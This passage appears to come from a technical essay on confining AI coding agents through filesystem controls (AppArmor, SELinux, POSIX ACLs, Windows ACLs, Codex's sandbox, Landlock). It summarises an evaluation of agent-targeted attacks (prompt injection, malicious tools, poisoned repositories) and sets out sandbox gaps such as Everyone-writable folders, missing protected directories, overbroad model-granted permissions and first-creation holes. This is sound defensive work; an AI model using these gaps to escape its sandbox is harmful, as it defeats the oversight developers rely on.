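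Cowan and Smalley also argued about files that do not exist yet. Cowan said that AppArmor could let a program create `/tmp/foo` but not `/tmp/bar`, while SELinux, as far as Cowan knew, could only allow or forbid creating files in the directory as a whole. Smalley proposed using separate tools for sensitive files, or changing the editing tools to preserve labels, which would be more work but "the right technical approach". That may suit a server with a fixed set of administrative tools, but a coding agent creates ordinary source files and `settings.json` with the same tools in the same folder, so Cowan's distinction is more useful there. Smalley had the better case on temporary files. Their names are often random, so a path rule is little help in telling them apart, while a label can record which program created each one.

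At the Linux Kernel Summit in July 2006, Smalley showed a slide titled "pathname-based mechanism considered harmful". Linus Torvalds, who has the last word on the kernel, was among those who didn't think path rules should keep AppArmor out, according to *Kernel Summit 2006* (2006), a report by the Linux news site LWN. In the comments below the report, Cowan replied well to the objection about multiple names, arguing that they are a problem for a deny-list but AppArmor uses an allow-list. If the policy allows one name for a file, a second name hardly matters, and an attacker gains nothing from a name the policy doesn't allow. This defence doesn't apply to the deny exceptions inside a coding agent's project, where a second name for a protected file could get around the rule.

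By 2007 the critics had turned to renaming. Pavel Machek (2007) objected that path-based permissions can change when a file is moved or linked, which isn't supposed to happen under the Unix standard. Machek and others suggested keeping labels in the kernel and having a background program relabel files after each move. Cowan (2007) replied that Novell had built a label-based prototype and found no reasonable way to handle a renamed directory tree. One administrator had reported that relabelling a filesystem took 30 minutes. If a company launched a new website by moving its folder into place, visitors would find some pages broken until the relabelling finished. With path rules, the new permissions apply at once. Cowan added that SELinux doesn't have this problem, because nobody expects its permissions to follow names.

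Neither side persuaded the other. Linux kept its general interface for security modules, and AppArmor joined SELinux in the main kernel in 2010.

### Links, moved folders and letter case

Extra hard links (additional directory entries for one file) mainly weaken rules about existing files, because a file that doesn't exist yet has no second name. AppArmor defends against them by controlling the creation of links, and Seatbelt does so by checking its write rules when a process makes a link. Symbolic links can also affect files created later, because a link higher up in the path lets a program create the same file under a different name. Seatbelt therefore resolves symbolic links before it compares paths, which people who write profiles can overlook. On macOS, for example, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so rules must use `/private/tmp` to match, according to a comment in the source code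 of Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent.

Moving a parent directory changes the path of every file below it without touching those files. A rule that names the full path then stops matching, although a pattern that depends only on the end of the path, such as `**/*.env`, still works. To prevent this, the policy has to block moves of any directory that contains a protected path and check the destination of every other move. This is less convenient for developers, because the agent can no longer reorganise those directories.

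Letter case is a problem mainly for new files, which have no stored spelling to compare with the rule. A checker can guard against this by ignoring case when it matches names, as Commey's prototype does. On a disk that distinguishes case, this also blocks a few harmless names, which seems a minor drawback.

### Why Linux sandboxes for agents use masks anyway

AppArmor, which has been part of Linux for years, could deny writes to a missing `settings.json` without a placeholder. But an administrator has to load its profiles, and a coding agent needs a different policy for each project and sometimes for each command. Asking for an administrator's password every time would defeat the purpose of a tool that developers run from their own accounts. Many Linux systems also don't use AppArmor, and it appears in the Codex setup instructions only as an obstacle to running bubblewrap.

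A process can apply Landlock to itself without an administrator, but Landlock grants access by directory tree, so it is poorly suited to small exceptions inside an accessible folder. OpenAI keeps an older Landlock sandbox as an option in Codex but uses it only for simple policies. Policies with exceptions nested inside writable folders still use bubblewrap.

As a result, one product can give different protection on different computers. In its *Sandboxing* documentation, Zed promises that the agent cannot write to a project's `.git` folder, but warns that on Linux an agent with access to a folder that isn't a repository could create `.git` there. Zed's engineers explain that when a user approves writing to a path, the sandbox should open exactly the folder the user had in mind. Because the path can lead somewhere else a moment later, Zed holds on to the approved object itself. This is safer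 when a rule grants access, but it doesn't work for a rule that forbids creating something, because there is no object to hold yet.

### Deciding each access as it happens

Linux also offers a way to check names without AppArmor. Its seccomp feature can pause a system call (a program's request to the kernel) and pass it to a supervising process, which allows or refuses it. The supervisor can be an ordinary program with a list of rules. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) adds a language model for requests that no rule covers.

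AgentBouncer turns each system call into a triple of operation, resource and access mode, for example opening `~/.bashrc` for writing. It then looks for an answer in this order:

1. a decision that the model already made on the same request during the current task
2. a fixed profile, which by default has 60 allowing rules and no denying ones
3. a broader permission that the model gave earlier for a whole directory
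4. a new decision by the model

The model receives the user's task, the command the agent is running and the agent's stated reason for it. It assesses whether the access is necessary and whether it is safe. It should refuse any unsafe access, and it must be more certain that an access is safe when the access looks less necessary. For example, an agent may write to `~/.bashrc`, a shell startup file, if it has to add a folder to the user's search path, but not if it is updating a README. A fixed path rule can't make that distinction. This check also doesn't require anyone to anticipate the file when setting the policy.

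Joos and Pradel tested the system on 340 attacks. They took 85 harmful goals, such as deleting system files or sending credentials to a stranger, and attempted each through an injected prompt, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned repository. Meanwhile the agent worked on real programming tasks. They compared AgentBouncer with several existing defences, two of which appear here:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when there was no attack |
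|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules on the agent's commands | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| AgentSentinel, a model that reviews events afterwards | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed profile without the model | 0% | 8.24% |

AgentSentinel did worse partly because it kills a process after a harmful event, and in 24 attacks the full damage was already done by then. The profile in the last row allows only what is on a short list. It stopped every attack, but it also stopped the agent from saving changes to the project.

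Asking a model about every system call would have taken over 25 hours per task. With the profile and the stored decisions, the model had to decide only about 8 of some 28,000 requests. An average task still took 108 seconds instead of 60 and cost about a third of a cent more.

Attacks succeeded more often with one handoff file, `~/.bashrc`, which the user's shell runs later. Of the 20 attacks that wrote malicious code into it, 5 succeeded, compared with roughly one in ten overall. The model's input identifies the file the agent wants to write but doesn't include what will go into it. Joos and Pradel suggest adding the contents, and they acknowledge that a step may not look unsafe if it takes effect only after the agent has finished. They didn't compare AgentBouncer with an operating-system sandbox. Many of their attacks changed system files, which Codex's bubblewrap sandbox already makes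 read-only, so the results don't show how much protection a model would add to such a sandbox.

The permissions stored in the third step can bring back the problem with resources created later. When a test writes one temporary file, the model may allow access to the whole temporary folder, including files added later. If it did the same for `project`, access to a new `settings.json` would be allowed without review. AgentBouncer instructs the model to grant access to a whole directory only if everything below it is equally safe, but the model doesn't always judge this well. In one run, it let a harmless command read a list of active processors and extended the permission to all of `/sys`, where Linux exposes kernel settings. A malicious tool later read one of those settings without being checked. Such overly broad permissions accounted for 2 of the 36 successful attacks.

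Developers can guard against this by adding deny rules to the fixed profile for files they already know are dangerous. AgentBouncer checks that profile before any permission the model gave for a directory. A deny rule for `project/settings.json`, like any other name rule, would apply whether or not the file exists. The model would still decide about unlisted names.

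## Giving each file its permissions when it is created

A creation rule sets a file's permissions when the file is created, whatever its name, so it covers both a test run's `tmp8f3a.log` and the `notes-old.txt` in which a colleague saves a password. A name rule would protect these files only if somebody had thought of their names in advance. Permissions set at creation are in place before any other program can open the file, apply under every name that leads to it, and remain after a restart.

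Administrators of shared storage often need each new file to get its permissions at creation. Cloudera's *Default ACLs*, part of the documentation for a data-storage product, describes the typical case, in which an access policy for a whole directory tree must also cover files people add later.

Most creation rules distinguish between users, so they can restrict a coding agent only if it has its own identity. In the examples so far, the agent has run as the developer, Ana. Suppose she instead gives it a separate account named `agent` and wants to control what that account can do with new files in `project`.

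### POSIX access control lists

Ordinary Unix permissions cover the owner, one group and everyone else. An *access control list* (ACL) adds entries for other named users and groups. Linux's version comes from a draft of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems. According to Grünbacher's *POSIX Access Control Lists on Linux*, the draft lost its sponsorship in January 1998 and vendors implemented different versions, so Unix systems still differ in some details.

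Every file and directory has an *access list*, which determines who may use it. A directory can also have a *default list*, which isn't used directly in access checks but serves as a template for whatever people create there. A new file receives a copy of the default list as its access list. A new subdirectory does too, and it also receives a copy as its own default list, so the same defaults apply to whatever people create inside it.

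Because these are copies, a change to a default list does not reach anything that already exists. The Linux command for editing both kinds of list is `setfacl`. Its `-R` option works through all existing files and directories, and its `-d` option edits default lists. If no directory in `project` has a default list yet, the agent gets its entry in these cases:

| Command | Existing files | New file directly in `project` | New file in an existing subfolder |
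|---|---|---|---|
| `setfacl -R -m u:agent:rwX project` | Yes | No | No |
| `setfacl -d -m u:agent:rwX project` | No | Yes | No |
| `setfacl -R -d -m u:agent:rwX project` | No | Yes | Yes |

Ana needs both the first and third commands to cover everything, and can combine them as `setfacl -R -m u:agent:rwX,d:u:agent:rwX project`. Databases similarly separate grants on existing tables from default privileges for later ones. The failure marked "No" at the end of the second row is easy to miss because a quick test in the top folder would succeed.

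### How Linux computes the new list

Suppose `project` has these default entries:

```
user::rwx
user:agent:rwx
group::r-x
mask::rwx
other::---
```

The first entry is for the owner, whoever that turns out to be. The mask is an upper limit on what named users and all groups can get. Now one of Ana's programs creates `report.txt` and requests mode 0644, meaning read and write for the owner and read for the group and others. Linux combines the mode with the default list and keeps only what both allow:

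- owner: `rwx` and `rw-` give `rw-`
- mask: `rwx` and `r--` give `r--`
- others: `---` and `r--` give `---`

The group digit of the mode limits the mask and leaves the group's own entry alone. The new file has this list:

```
user::rw-
user:agent:rwx    #effective:r--
group::r-x        #effective:r--
mask::r--
other::---
```

The agent's entry still contains `rwx`, but the agent can only read `report.txt`. This limit applies only because Ana created the file. If the agent had created it, the agent would be its owner. Linux uses only the owner's entry for a file's owner, according to Gruenbacher's *acl(5)* (2002), so the agent would be able to read and write the file.

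The mask exists for programs that don't support ACLs. Such a program makes a file private by clearing the permission bits for the group and for others. Since the group bits control the mask, this also blocks every named user. Their entries stay in the list and take effect again if somebody adds permissions back to the mask. For example, a compiler can create a file with restricted permissions and mark it executable later, and the right users end up with access.

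The disadvantage is that the program creating the file partly decides what the agent can do with it. With the default list above, the agent gets the following access to files that Ana's programs create:

| Mode the program requests | New mask | Agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| 0666, as the `touch` command does | `rw-` | Read and write |
| 0644 | `r--` | Read |
| 0600, common for private keys | `---` | None |

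Copying can have the same effect. The `cp` command normally bases the new file's mode on the original's, so a copy of a 0644 file is read-only for the agent even in a folder whose default list grants the agent full access. Ana would have to raise the mask by hand.

A bug in the Linux kernel can also defeat entries that deny access. Suppose Ana wants to hide new files from the agent but let other users read them, so she sets the default entries `user:agent:---`, `group::---` and `other::r--`. Unless she specifies a mask, `setfacl` computes an empty one from the agent's and the group's entries. *A bug in Linux ACL implementation* (Janáček, 2024) reports that when the mask is empty, the kernel skips the access control list and uses the ordinary permission bits. An agent outside the file's group then gets the permissions for others, so it could read a new file that inherited these entries if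 the program creating the file requested read permission for others, as mode 0644 does. Janáček demonstrated the bug on existing files with kernel 6.1, and the faulty code was still in the newest kernel in July 2024. An explicit default mask of `rwx` avoids the problem for files created with mode 0644 or 0666.

### The umask

Every Unix process has a *umask*, a set of permissions that the kernel normally removes from the files the process creates. With the usual umask of 022, a program that requests 0666 creates a file with 0644. But according to *umask(2)* in the Linux manual, Linux ignores the umask if the directory has a default list.

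The reason is that many installations put all ordinary users in one group and use a very restrictive umask to keep them out of each other's files. If the kernel applied that umask to a new file with inherited entries, it would lower the mask and cancel the permissions that an administrator had deliberately given to named users. According to Fields and Gruenbacher (2017), this made inherited entries useless in some common cases. Their internet standard, *Allowing Inheritable NFSv4 Access Control Entries to Override the Umask*, extends the Linux behaviour to network drives.

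FreeBSD, by contrast, kept the umask because its developers read the POSIX draft that way and wanted the most cautious default. Watson (2002), in *ACLs and new object creation*, defended this but saw strong arguments for the Linux approach, which lets a project directory have its own policy. In a reply, Schaufler (2002), of the computer maker SGI, recalled that the POSIX group had argued over the question and that SGI's Irix had recently switched to match Linux and Solaris.

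In *POSIX acls*, McEwan (2026) tested NetBSD 10 with a umask of 027 and a default ACL that gave a group full access. The group could only read new files. McEwan wanted group members to have access to everything in a shared folder regardless of each user's umask, as they did on an Arch Linux machine, and concluded that ACLs on NetBSD were no use for this.

For shared folders, the Linux choice seems better, since an administrator who sets a default list has been more specific than a user who sets a umask. Fields and Gruenbacher add that this choice has a long history and has caused no security issues. It can still mislead a developer who relies on a umask of 077 to keep new files private. If a program creates `.env` with mode 0666, the agent can read and write it, whatever Ana's umask is. If the program requests 0600 instead, the agent can do neither, because Linux still applies the requested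 mode.

### Inheritance in Windows

NTFS, the standard Windows filesystem, also attaches an access control list to each file, but its entries can deny access as well as allow it. When a program opens a file, Windows consults only the file's own list. A rule on the folder affects the file's permissions only if Windows has copied it there. Each entry on a folder therefore has flags that control the copying, according to Microsoft's *ACE Inheritance Rules* and *Inheritance Flags*:

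| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| `OBJECT_INHERIT_ACE` | New files receive the entry. Subfolders pass it on to their own files. |
| `CONTAINER_INHERIT_ACE` | New subfolders receive the entry. |
| `NO_PROPAGATE_INHERIT_ACE` | The entry goes down one level and stops. |
| `INHERIT_ONLY_ACE` | The entry does not apply to the folder itself, only to what inherits it. |

An entry with no flags protects the folder but not anything created in it. If an administrator forgets the flags, the rule still looks right in the folder's list.

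Windows copies a parent folder's inheritable entries to a file when the file is created, and to existing files when the parent's list changes. Before Windows 2000, only the copying to new files was automatic. Administrators could tick a box to replace the permissions on everything below a folder, but this erased any exceptions that users had made for individual files. Since Windows 2000, Windows has flagged which entries are inherited, so it can replace those and leave the exceptions alone.

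On Windows, a single inheritable entry on a folder can cover both existing and new files, whereas Linux needs an access entry and a default entry. Whether the Windows entry reaches existing files depends on the program that adds it. The newer function `SetNamedSecurityInfo` updates existing files, while the older `SetFileSecurity` changes only the folder, according to Microsoft's *Why doesn’t RegSetKeySecurity propagate inheritable ACEs, but SetSecurityInfo does?* (2020). If a script uses the older function to add a rule to `project`, the files already there remain unchanged.

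The order of the entries also matters. Windows reads a file's list from the top until the entries it has read allow everything the program requested or one of them denies it. In the standard order, given in Microsoft's *Order of ACEs in a DACL*, entries set directly on the file come first, with denials before permissions. Inherited entries follow, those from the parent folder before those from the grandparent. Suppose the administrator has put an inheritable denial on `project`, and somebody then sets a permission directly on a new file:

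```
1. allow  agent  write    (set on the file)
2. deny   agent  write    (inherited from project)
```

Windows grants the write at line 1 and never reaches line 2. A denial overrides only the entries below it in the list, though many administrators expect it to override every entry. This order lets a file's own entries override inherited ones, which is convenient when one file needs different treatment. However, an inherited denial can't reliably protect a new file if the agent or another program can edit that file's list.

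At the filesystem level, a copied file inherits permissions from its new folder, while a file moved within one volume keeps its permission list. According to Microsoft's *Inherited permissions are not automatically updated when you move folders*, the moved file's list can still show entries as inherited even though the new parent doesn't have them. Those entries disappear the next time somebody changes the list of the new parent or of the moved item. A file's permissions can therefore change weeks after the move because of an unrelated edit to the folder.

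But according to Microsoft's *Examine permissions when copying and moving files*, a moved file inherits permissions from its new parent folder even within a volume. EXPTA's blog post *NTFS Inheritance Rule Change* (2009) dates this behaviour to Windows Vista and Server 2008. The version of Windows can't fully explain the difference, because Microsoft's article about outdated entries covers the later Server 2012 R2. Probably some programs update the permissions list after moving a file and others don't. It's worth checking files' permissions after moving them into a protected folder.

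### What the creator can undo

The creator of a file usually owns it, and on both Unix and Windows an owner can normally change its permissions. If the agent creates `settings.json`, it can remove any restriction the file inherited. In the 2020 article, Microsoft accepts this as part of the design. It treats an inheritable entry as a wish, and if creators ignore it, "that's their decision". That is reasonable when the creator is a colleague who knows what the file is for, but a program influenced by a planted instruction should not have the same freedom.

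On Windows, an administrator can add an inheritable entry for a special identity named OWNER RIGHTS, which replaces the owner's automatic right to edit a file's access control list. This is a partial remedy, because a program may still be able to supply its own list when it creates the file. POSIX access control lists have no equivalent to OWNER RIGHTS.

On Unix, write access to `project` still lets the agent delete and replace Ana's read-only `settings.json`. Now that the agent has its own account, setting the sticky bit on the folder prevents this if Ana owns both the folder and the file. But then the agent can't delete or rename any of Ana's source files either, which breaks tools such as git that replace files instead of editing them in place. Windows is more flexible because it has separate rights for creating files in a folder and deleting what is already in it.

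Moving a file can also leave it with the wrong permissions on Linux, because `mv` preserves ACLs. Suppose `project/secrets` has a default list that excludes the agent, and Ana moves an existing `.env` into it from `project`. The file keeps its old entry for the agent. Ana would have to copy the file and delete the original, or correct its list after the move. Editors that replace a file when saving it are less of a problem here than they are for masks, because a new version created in `secrets` inherits the right list.

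### SELinux labels

SELinux, the label-based system in the AppArmor dispute, does not let a file's owner control the rules. Its policy is *mandatory*, which means an administrator sets it for the whole machine and ordinary users cannot change it. Every process and file has a label, and the most important part of the label is its *type*. The policy lists what processes of one type may do to files of another, and the kernel blocks everything else. Ordinary permissions still apply.

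A new file takes the type of its parent directory unless the policy contains a *type transition* for that combination of process and directory. Since 2011, a transition can also depend on the file's name. A simplified policy for the running example might contain these lines:

```
allow agent_t project_t : dir  { search write add_name remove_name };
allow agent_t project_t : file { create open read write rename unlink };
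type_transition agent_t project_t : file agent_config_t "settings.json";
```

The agent runs with type `agent_t`, and the project's files have type `project_t`. The first two lines let the agent work on those files normally. The third line gives a new file the type `agent_config_t` if an `agent_t` process creates it under the name `settings.json`, but it grants no permissions. No line allows the agent to create files of that type, so the kernel denies the request before the file exists.

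This closes the first-creation gap for direct creation, which POSIX lists cannot do. It also lets SELinux handle Cowan's 2006 example, where one filename in a directory is allowed and another is forbidden. But the rule compares only the last part of the path, and in its standard form it needs an exact match, so it can't cover a pattern like `*.env`. The rule applies in every directory of type `project_t`. If the web application needs its own `settings.json` in a subfolder, the agent can't create it unless the subfolder has a different type.

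Even a process that owns a file needs the policy's permission to change its label. The policy must allow the process to relabel files of the old type and to assign the new one. To delete or rename a file, the process needs permission for the file's type as well as access to the directory. Once `settings.json` exists with type `agent_config_t`, the agent can't delete it, rename it or move another file over it.

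If `settings.json` does not exist yet, a file moved to that name can still have the wrong type, because the kernel does not apply the transition rule to moves. For example, a draft with type `project_t` would keep that type after the move. Ana can prevent this by creating the settings file in advance and giving it the protected type, as a placeholder that lasts between sessions.

SELinux also has a list of path patterns, in files named `file_contexts`. An entry such as the following assigns a type to everything below a directory:

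```
/srv/www(/.*)?    system_u:object_r:httpd_sys_content_t:s0
```

An SELinux file-context pattern specifies labels by file path, but the kernel never reads it. Tools such as `restorecon` do, and they relabel the files that exist when they run. Package installers and some system services also look up the right label before they create a file. Ordinary programs don't, so their new files get their type from the directory or from a transition rule. Adding a pattern therefore changes no existing labels until the administrator runs `restorecon`, and even then the pattern isn't applied to files that ordinary programs create later. A background program can watch for new files and relabel them, but they have the wrong type until it does.

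Web administrators often run into this when they write a page in their home directory and move it into the web server's folder. The page keeps the type for home files, so the server can't read it. That mistake is safe and easy to notice. If somebody moves a public page into a private folder, nothing fails, and the server may still be able to read it.

Labels would suit an agent better than POSIX lists do, but few developers could set them up. On Fedora and Red Hat systems, programs that a user starts, including an agent started from a terminal, normally run with a type that SELinux hardly restricts. Confining the agent requires a policy module that defines `agent_t`, and only an administrator can load one. AppArmor profiles also have to be loaded by an administrator.

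### Codex on Windows

OpenAI built its native Windows sandbox for Codex on access control lists. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the existing Windows tools did not fit. AppContainer, a sandbox built into Windows, suits programs whose required files are known in advance. Windows Sandbox runs programs in a disposable virtual machine, away from the developer's real files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it. Integrity levels, which rank files and processes by trust level, would have opened the project to every low-trust process on the machine.

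The first version ran commands under Ana's own account and still managed to give the agent a separate identity. Windows identifies users and groups by security identifiers (SIDs), and a program can make up a SID that belongs to nobody. Codex created one named `sandbox-write`. It then started each command with a *write-restricted token*, a set of credentials that makes Windows check every write twice:

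allow a write if Ana's account may write there, and at least one SID on the token's restricted list may write there

Setup gives `sandbox-write` permission to write, execute and delete in the project and in any other folders Ana has made writable. It then denies the same SID write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` in the project. The second check normally fails everywhere else, because `sandbox-write` has no permission there.

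The general permission works as a creation rule because Windows copies it from the project folder to new files without further action by Codex. The agent can edit files that Ana adds tomorrow only if they inherit this entry. The denials depend on particular folders. If `.git` exists, the denial on it comes before the permission it inherits from the project. If the denial is inheritable, a new file inside `.git` gets both entries in the same order, so the agent can't write to that file either.

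Setup can't add a denial to the permission list of a `.codex` folder that doesn't exist. Unless setup creates the folder first, a command in the sandbox could create it, and the new folder would inherit the project's write permission. Wiesen does not describe what Codex does when the folder is missing. In its general documentation, OpenAI promises to protect `.codex` and `.agents` only if they exist as directories, so Windows users should create both before starting the agent.

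Wiesen acknowledges the drawbacks. Setup can be slow, depending on how the project is laid out, presumably because Windows has to update every existing file's permission list. Changing the policy can mean repeating that work, whereas on macOS Codex only has to generate a different Seatbelt profile. The entries also stay on the developer's disk, although they refer to a SID that nothing else uses. This may matter when a developer works on several projects, because setup reuses the SID if it already exists. Unless Codex removes old entries or uses separate SIDs, a session in one project could write to another that the developer opened earlier.

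The current version, which OpenAI calls elevated, keeps the two checks but runs commands under separate Windows accounts created for Codex. OpenAI made this change mainly to control network access, because Windows Firewall could not single out commands that ran as Ana. Setup now needs an administrator's approval. If a company's policy prevents that, Codex can fall back on the first design, according to OpenAI's *Windows*.

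Codex is supposed to be able to read whatever the developer can, but Windows doesn't normally let the new sandbox accounts read another user's profile folder. Setup therefore gives them read permission on several locations, including Ana's profile folder. If those permission entries are inheritable, an access token that another program saves in the profile next week will be readable from the sandbox as soon as it exists. In that case, the creation rule weakens confidentiality, because it applies the read permission to files that nobody has considered yet. Developers can also grant read access to another folder during a session, but only if the folder already exists.

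Neither version blocks writes to folders that everyone may write to. The restricted list on the token contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session and `Everyone`, the Windows group that includes all users. If a folder grants write access to `Everyone`, the second check succeeds without any permission for `sandbox-write`. OpenAI acknowledged in the documentation for an earlier, experimental sandbox that the sandbox could not prevent a command from writing, deleting or creating files in such folders. Codex scanned for these folders and recommended removing write access for `Everyone`.

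According to the current documentation, Codex still warns about these folders, and OpenAI advises users to remove write access for `Everyone` where appropriate, then restart Codex or run the setup again. A scan finds only folders that exist when it runs. If an installer later creates a folder that everyone can write to, the sandbox cannot fully protect it, and the developer may not find out until the next scan.

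## Allowing creation only in declared places

Masks, name rules and inherited permissions all start from an agent that may create files anywhere in `project`, so each dangerous file needs its own protection. A stricter policy treats creation as a separate right and grants it only in places the developer has declared, such as a folder for build output. If *C* is the set of declared places, the rule for creating a file at a path *p* is:

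allow if *p* is in *C*

The formula contains neither the deny exceptions nor the set of existing files, so the developer doesn't have to foresee anything about a new file. That is the best argument for this approach. Suppose an editor gains a feature next year that runs commands from a file named `.tasks.toml` at the top of a project. A deny-list written today would miss that file, but an agent with no right to create files at the top of `project` can't create it. An auditor only has to read *C* to know where new files can appear.

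### How Landlock decides

Landlock, which has been part of Linux since version 5.13, can enforce such a policy without an administrator's help, provided the kernel has it enabled. According to Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel documentation by the feature's author, a program confines itself in three steps:

1. It lists the operations it wants to control, such as reading files, writing to them or creating directories. Landlock denies these unless a rule allows them.
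2. It adds rules. For each rule, it opens a directory and names the operations to allow there and everywhere below.
3. It applies the rules to itself. From then on they also bind every process it starts, and it can add restrictions but never remove any.

Rules can only allow. When a process tries to use a file, the kernel walks from the file up through the directories above it, looking for a rule that grants the operation. One such rule is enough. A process can apply up to 16 sets of rules on top of each other, and then every set has to agree:

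allow operation *r* on path *p* if, in every set, either the program did not list *r*, or a rule on *p* or on a directory above it grants *r*

Moves between directories are an exception. Landlock always denies them unless a rule grants them.

Each rule attaches to a directory's inode, so the directory has to exist when the program adds the rule. Files created below it later get the same treatment as the older files next to them, because the kernel repeats the walk at each access.

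Landlock has separate rights for creating regular files, directories, symbolic links, sockets, named pipes and device files. Writing to an existing file and deleting one are also separate rights. A rule on `project` can therefore let the agent edit existing files there without letting it create any. This closes the first-creation gap for `settings.json` without naming that file. Landlock also restricts moves, which SELinux's creation rules miss. To move a file into a directory, a process needs the right to create that type of file there, and Landlock refuses the move if the file would gain rights it didn't have in its old location.

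However, if `settings.json` already exists, the agent can edit it. A mask has the reverse weakness, so the two methods complement each other. A launcher could have bubblewrap mount the existing file read-only and then apply Landlock. The mount has to come first because a process under Landlock's filesystem restrictions can't change mounts. The mount would still disappear if Ana's editor replaced the file when she saved it.

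An agent that can only edit existing files is also of limited use. It can fix a bug in `app.py` but can't add a source file, and git operations that replace files instead of editing them in place will fail.

### Closing a path inside an open folder

Landlock cannot express the policy in the running example, which lets the agent create anything in `project` except `settings.json`. When the agent tries to create a file there, the kernel checks for a rule that grants file creation on `project` or a directory above it. This check doesn't depend on the file's name, so the kernel either allows both `notes.txt` and `settings.json` or denies both. Adding more sets of rules doesn't help, because they also grant file creation for whole directories.

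Chikunov (2024), in *R/O protection for lower level dirs*, ran into this limit while trying to stop test scripts from changing installed files during a package build. These files were in a subfolder of the temporary directory, and the scripts needed to write freely in the rest of that directory. In a trial, Chikunov set rules to make the whole filesystem writable and `/home` read-only. Landlock accepted the rules without a warning, but the confined command still created a file in the home directory.

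Salaün replied that hard links and bind mounts can give a file several parent directories, which would be difficult to track. Programs also often have no information about which of two directories contains the other. If a policy makes the home directory read-only and the temporary directory writable, Landlock's additive rules let programs write temporary files even when one directory is inside the other. Salaün advised Chikunov to work out which directories need write access and grant it only there.

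Chikunov answered that this would mean redesigning a build system proven over time. Granting access to every existing item in the temporary directory except one wouldn't work either, because the scripts couldn't create anything at the directory's top level.

The same workaround causes fewer problems for a coding agent. Ana could allow creation in `project/src` and `project/tests` but not in `project` itself, so the agent could add source files but not `settings.json`. It could still create an editor's configuration folder inside `src`, which would matter if somebody later opened `src` as its own project.

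Justin Suess has proposed a kernel change that would let a rule stop inheriting rights from the directories above it. The first version, *[PATCH 0/3] Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT* (Suess, 2025), gave the example of a writable `/a` containing a read-only `/a/b`, which Landlock currently treats as writable too. *[PATCH v7 00/10] Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT* (Suess, 2026) describes a case closer to an agent's, with a writable home folder in which `~/.bashrc` and `~/.ssh` stay closed.

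The proposal would also stop a confined process from moving, deleting or linking a protected object or any directory above it. Otherwise, a process could move a protected folder, and the sandbox's next session would apply its rules to whatever then had the folder's old name.

The proposal was not in the kernel by October 2026. *[PATCH v9 6/9] landlock* (Suess, 2026), from the ninth version in June 2026, reserved version 11 of Landlock's interface for it. But the kernel documentation for October assigns version 11 to a different feature, and the only rule flag it lists silences log messages.

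Merging the proposal would add deny exceptions to Landlock, but they would cover only files that exist when the policy is set. Landlock attaches rules to inodes, and a missing `settings.json` has no inode, so a launcher would have to create an empty file there before it could protect the path.

Wang (2025), in *[PATCH v3 1/5] landlock*, pointed out that protecting a directory doesn't protect a folder deep inside it if a bind mount also makes that folder available elsewhere. In the same thread, Suess (2025) agreed but left existing mounts to whoever builds the sandbox, because tracking them in the kernel would be complicated and probably slow. That is reasonable where Landlock works alone, since a confined process can't add mounts. But Bubblewrap builds its whole view from bind mounts, so anyone combining the two would have to check every mount.

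### Operations added in later kernels

Landlock's second limit is that it restricts only the operations the program lists in the first step. It does not restrict any others, including those that Landlock could not control until after the program's release.

For example, Landlock could not deny truncation (cutting a file short or emptying it) before the third version of its interface, and denying the right to write doesn't prevent it. If a program written for an earlier version made `project` read-only, the agent could still empty any file in it. If one of those files contained rules restricting the agent, emptying it would remove them. Running the program on a newer kernel wouldn't help, because the program's list of operations would still lack truncation.

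Later versions of Landlock added control over device commands, UDP network traffic and connections to sockets that appear as files. Control over these sockets matters for creation because a process that can't create a file itself may be able to use a socket to have a service create it. Anthropic warns that letting sandboxed commands use Docker's control socket would in effect give them access to the host system. As of October 2026, Landlock still can't restrict changes to a file's permission bits or owner. An agent that runs as Ana and has only read access to `project` could therefore make her private files there readable to other users.

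Salaün explains that a kernel update should not make an existing sandbox stricter, since this could break applications. This is a good reason for a document viewer that nobody has maintained for years, but a weaker one for a coding agent whose developers update it constantly and could revise the list for each new kernel.

Starting with version 12, Landlock takes a different approach to the *capabilities* (separate pieces of an administrator's power) and types of namespace that a program's processes may use. Once a program declares one of these categories, Landlock denies every member that no rule allows, including members that future kernels add. A process keeps the namespaces it is already in, and the rules decide which types it may create or join later.

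Older kernels can't control some of the operations that a program's policy may restrict. Salaün recommends that the program drop those operations from its policy and apply the rest. The same program can then protect less on one computer than on another, and a user may not notice. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an agent sandbox built on Landlock that instead refuses to start if the kernel's Landlock interface is older than version 6.

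### A read-only project and a separate output folder

Landlock can open a path inside a closed folder but can't close one inside an open folder, so it makes sense to begin with a closed project. In simplified form, Ana's policy might be:

```
/usr                   read, execute
/home/ana/project      read
/home/ana/agent-out    read, write, delete, create files and directories
```

Salaün recommends keeping folders with different permissions side by side, so that the rights in each folder don't depend on its location. The table compares this policy with two others for the same project.

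| What the agent tries | `project` fully writable | Existing files in `project` editable, no creation | `project` read-only, `agent-out` writable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit `project/app.py` | Allowed | Allowed | Refused, but it can edit a copy in `agent-out` |
| Add a source file to `project` | Allowed | Refused | Refused, but it can add one to `agent-out` |
| Create a missing `project/settings.json` | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
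| Change an existing `project/settings.json` | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Move a file to `project/settings.json` | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

Under the third policy, the agent copies the source code to `agent-out` and does its work there. It can also create `agent-out/settings.json`, which has no effect unless somebody starts the agent's software in that folder. If Ana later copies the entire folder over `project`, the settings file goes with it and the danger returns. She can avoid this by copying only the source files she asked for.

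Landlock has a separate right for creating symbolic links, so Ana can withhold it in `agent-out`. Otherwise the agent could leave a link there to a private key it can't read. If Ana's copying program followed the link, it would copy the key's contents into `project`, where the agent can read them. Withholding the right will break some package managers, because they create links during installation.

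Some tools have to write inside the project. Ana can declare `project/build` as a writable folder if it exists when the launcher adds the rule. The agent can't delete the folder itself, because permission to delete within a folder covers only its contents. But if Ana deletes and recreates `build` from an ordinary terminal, the new folder has a new inode, and the agent can't write to it until the launcher applies the rules again. This failure is inconvenient but safe, as it is with OpenBSD's `unveil`.

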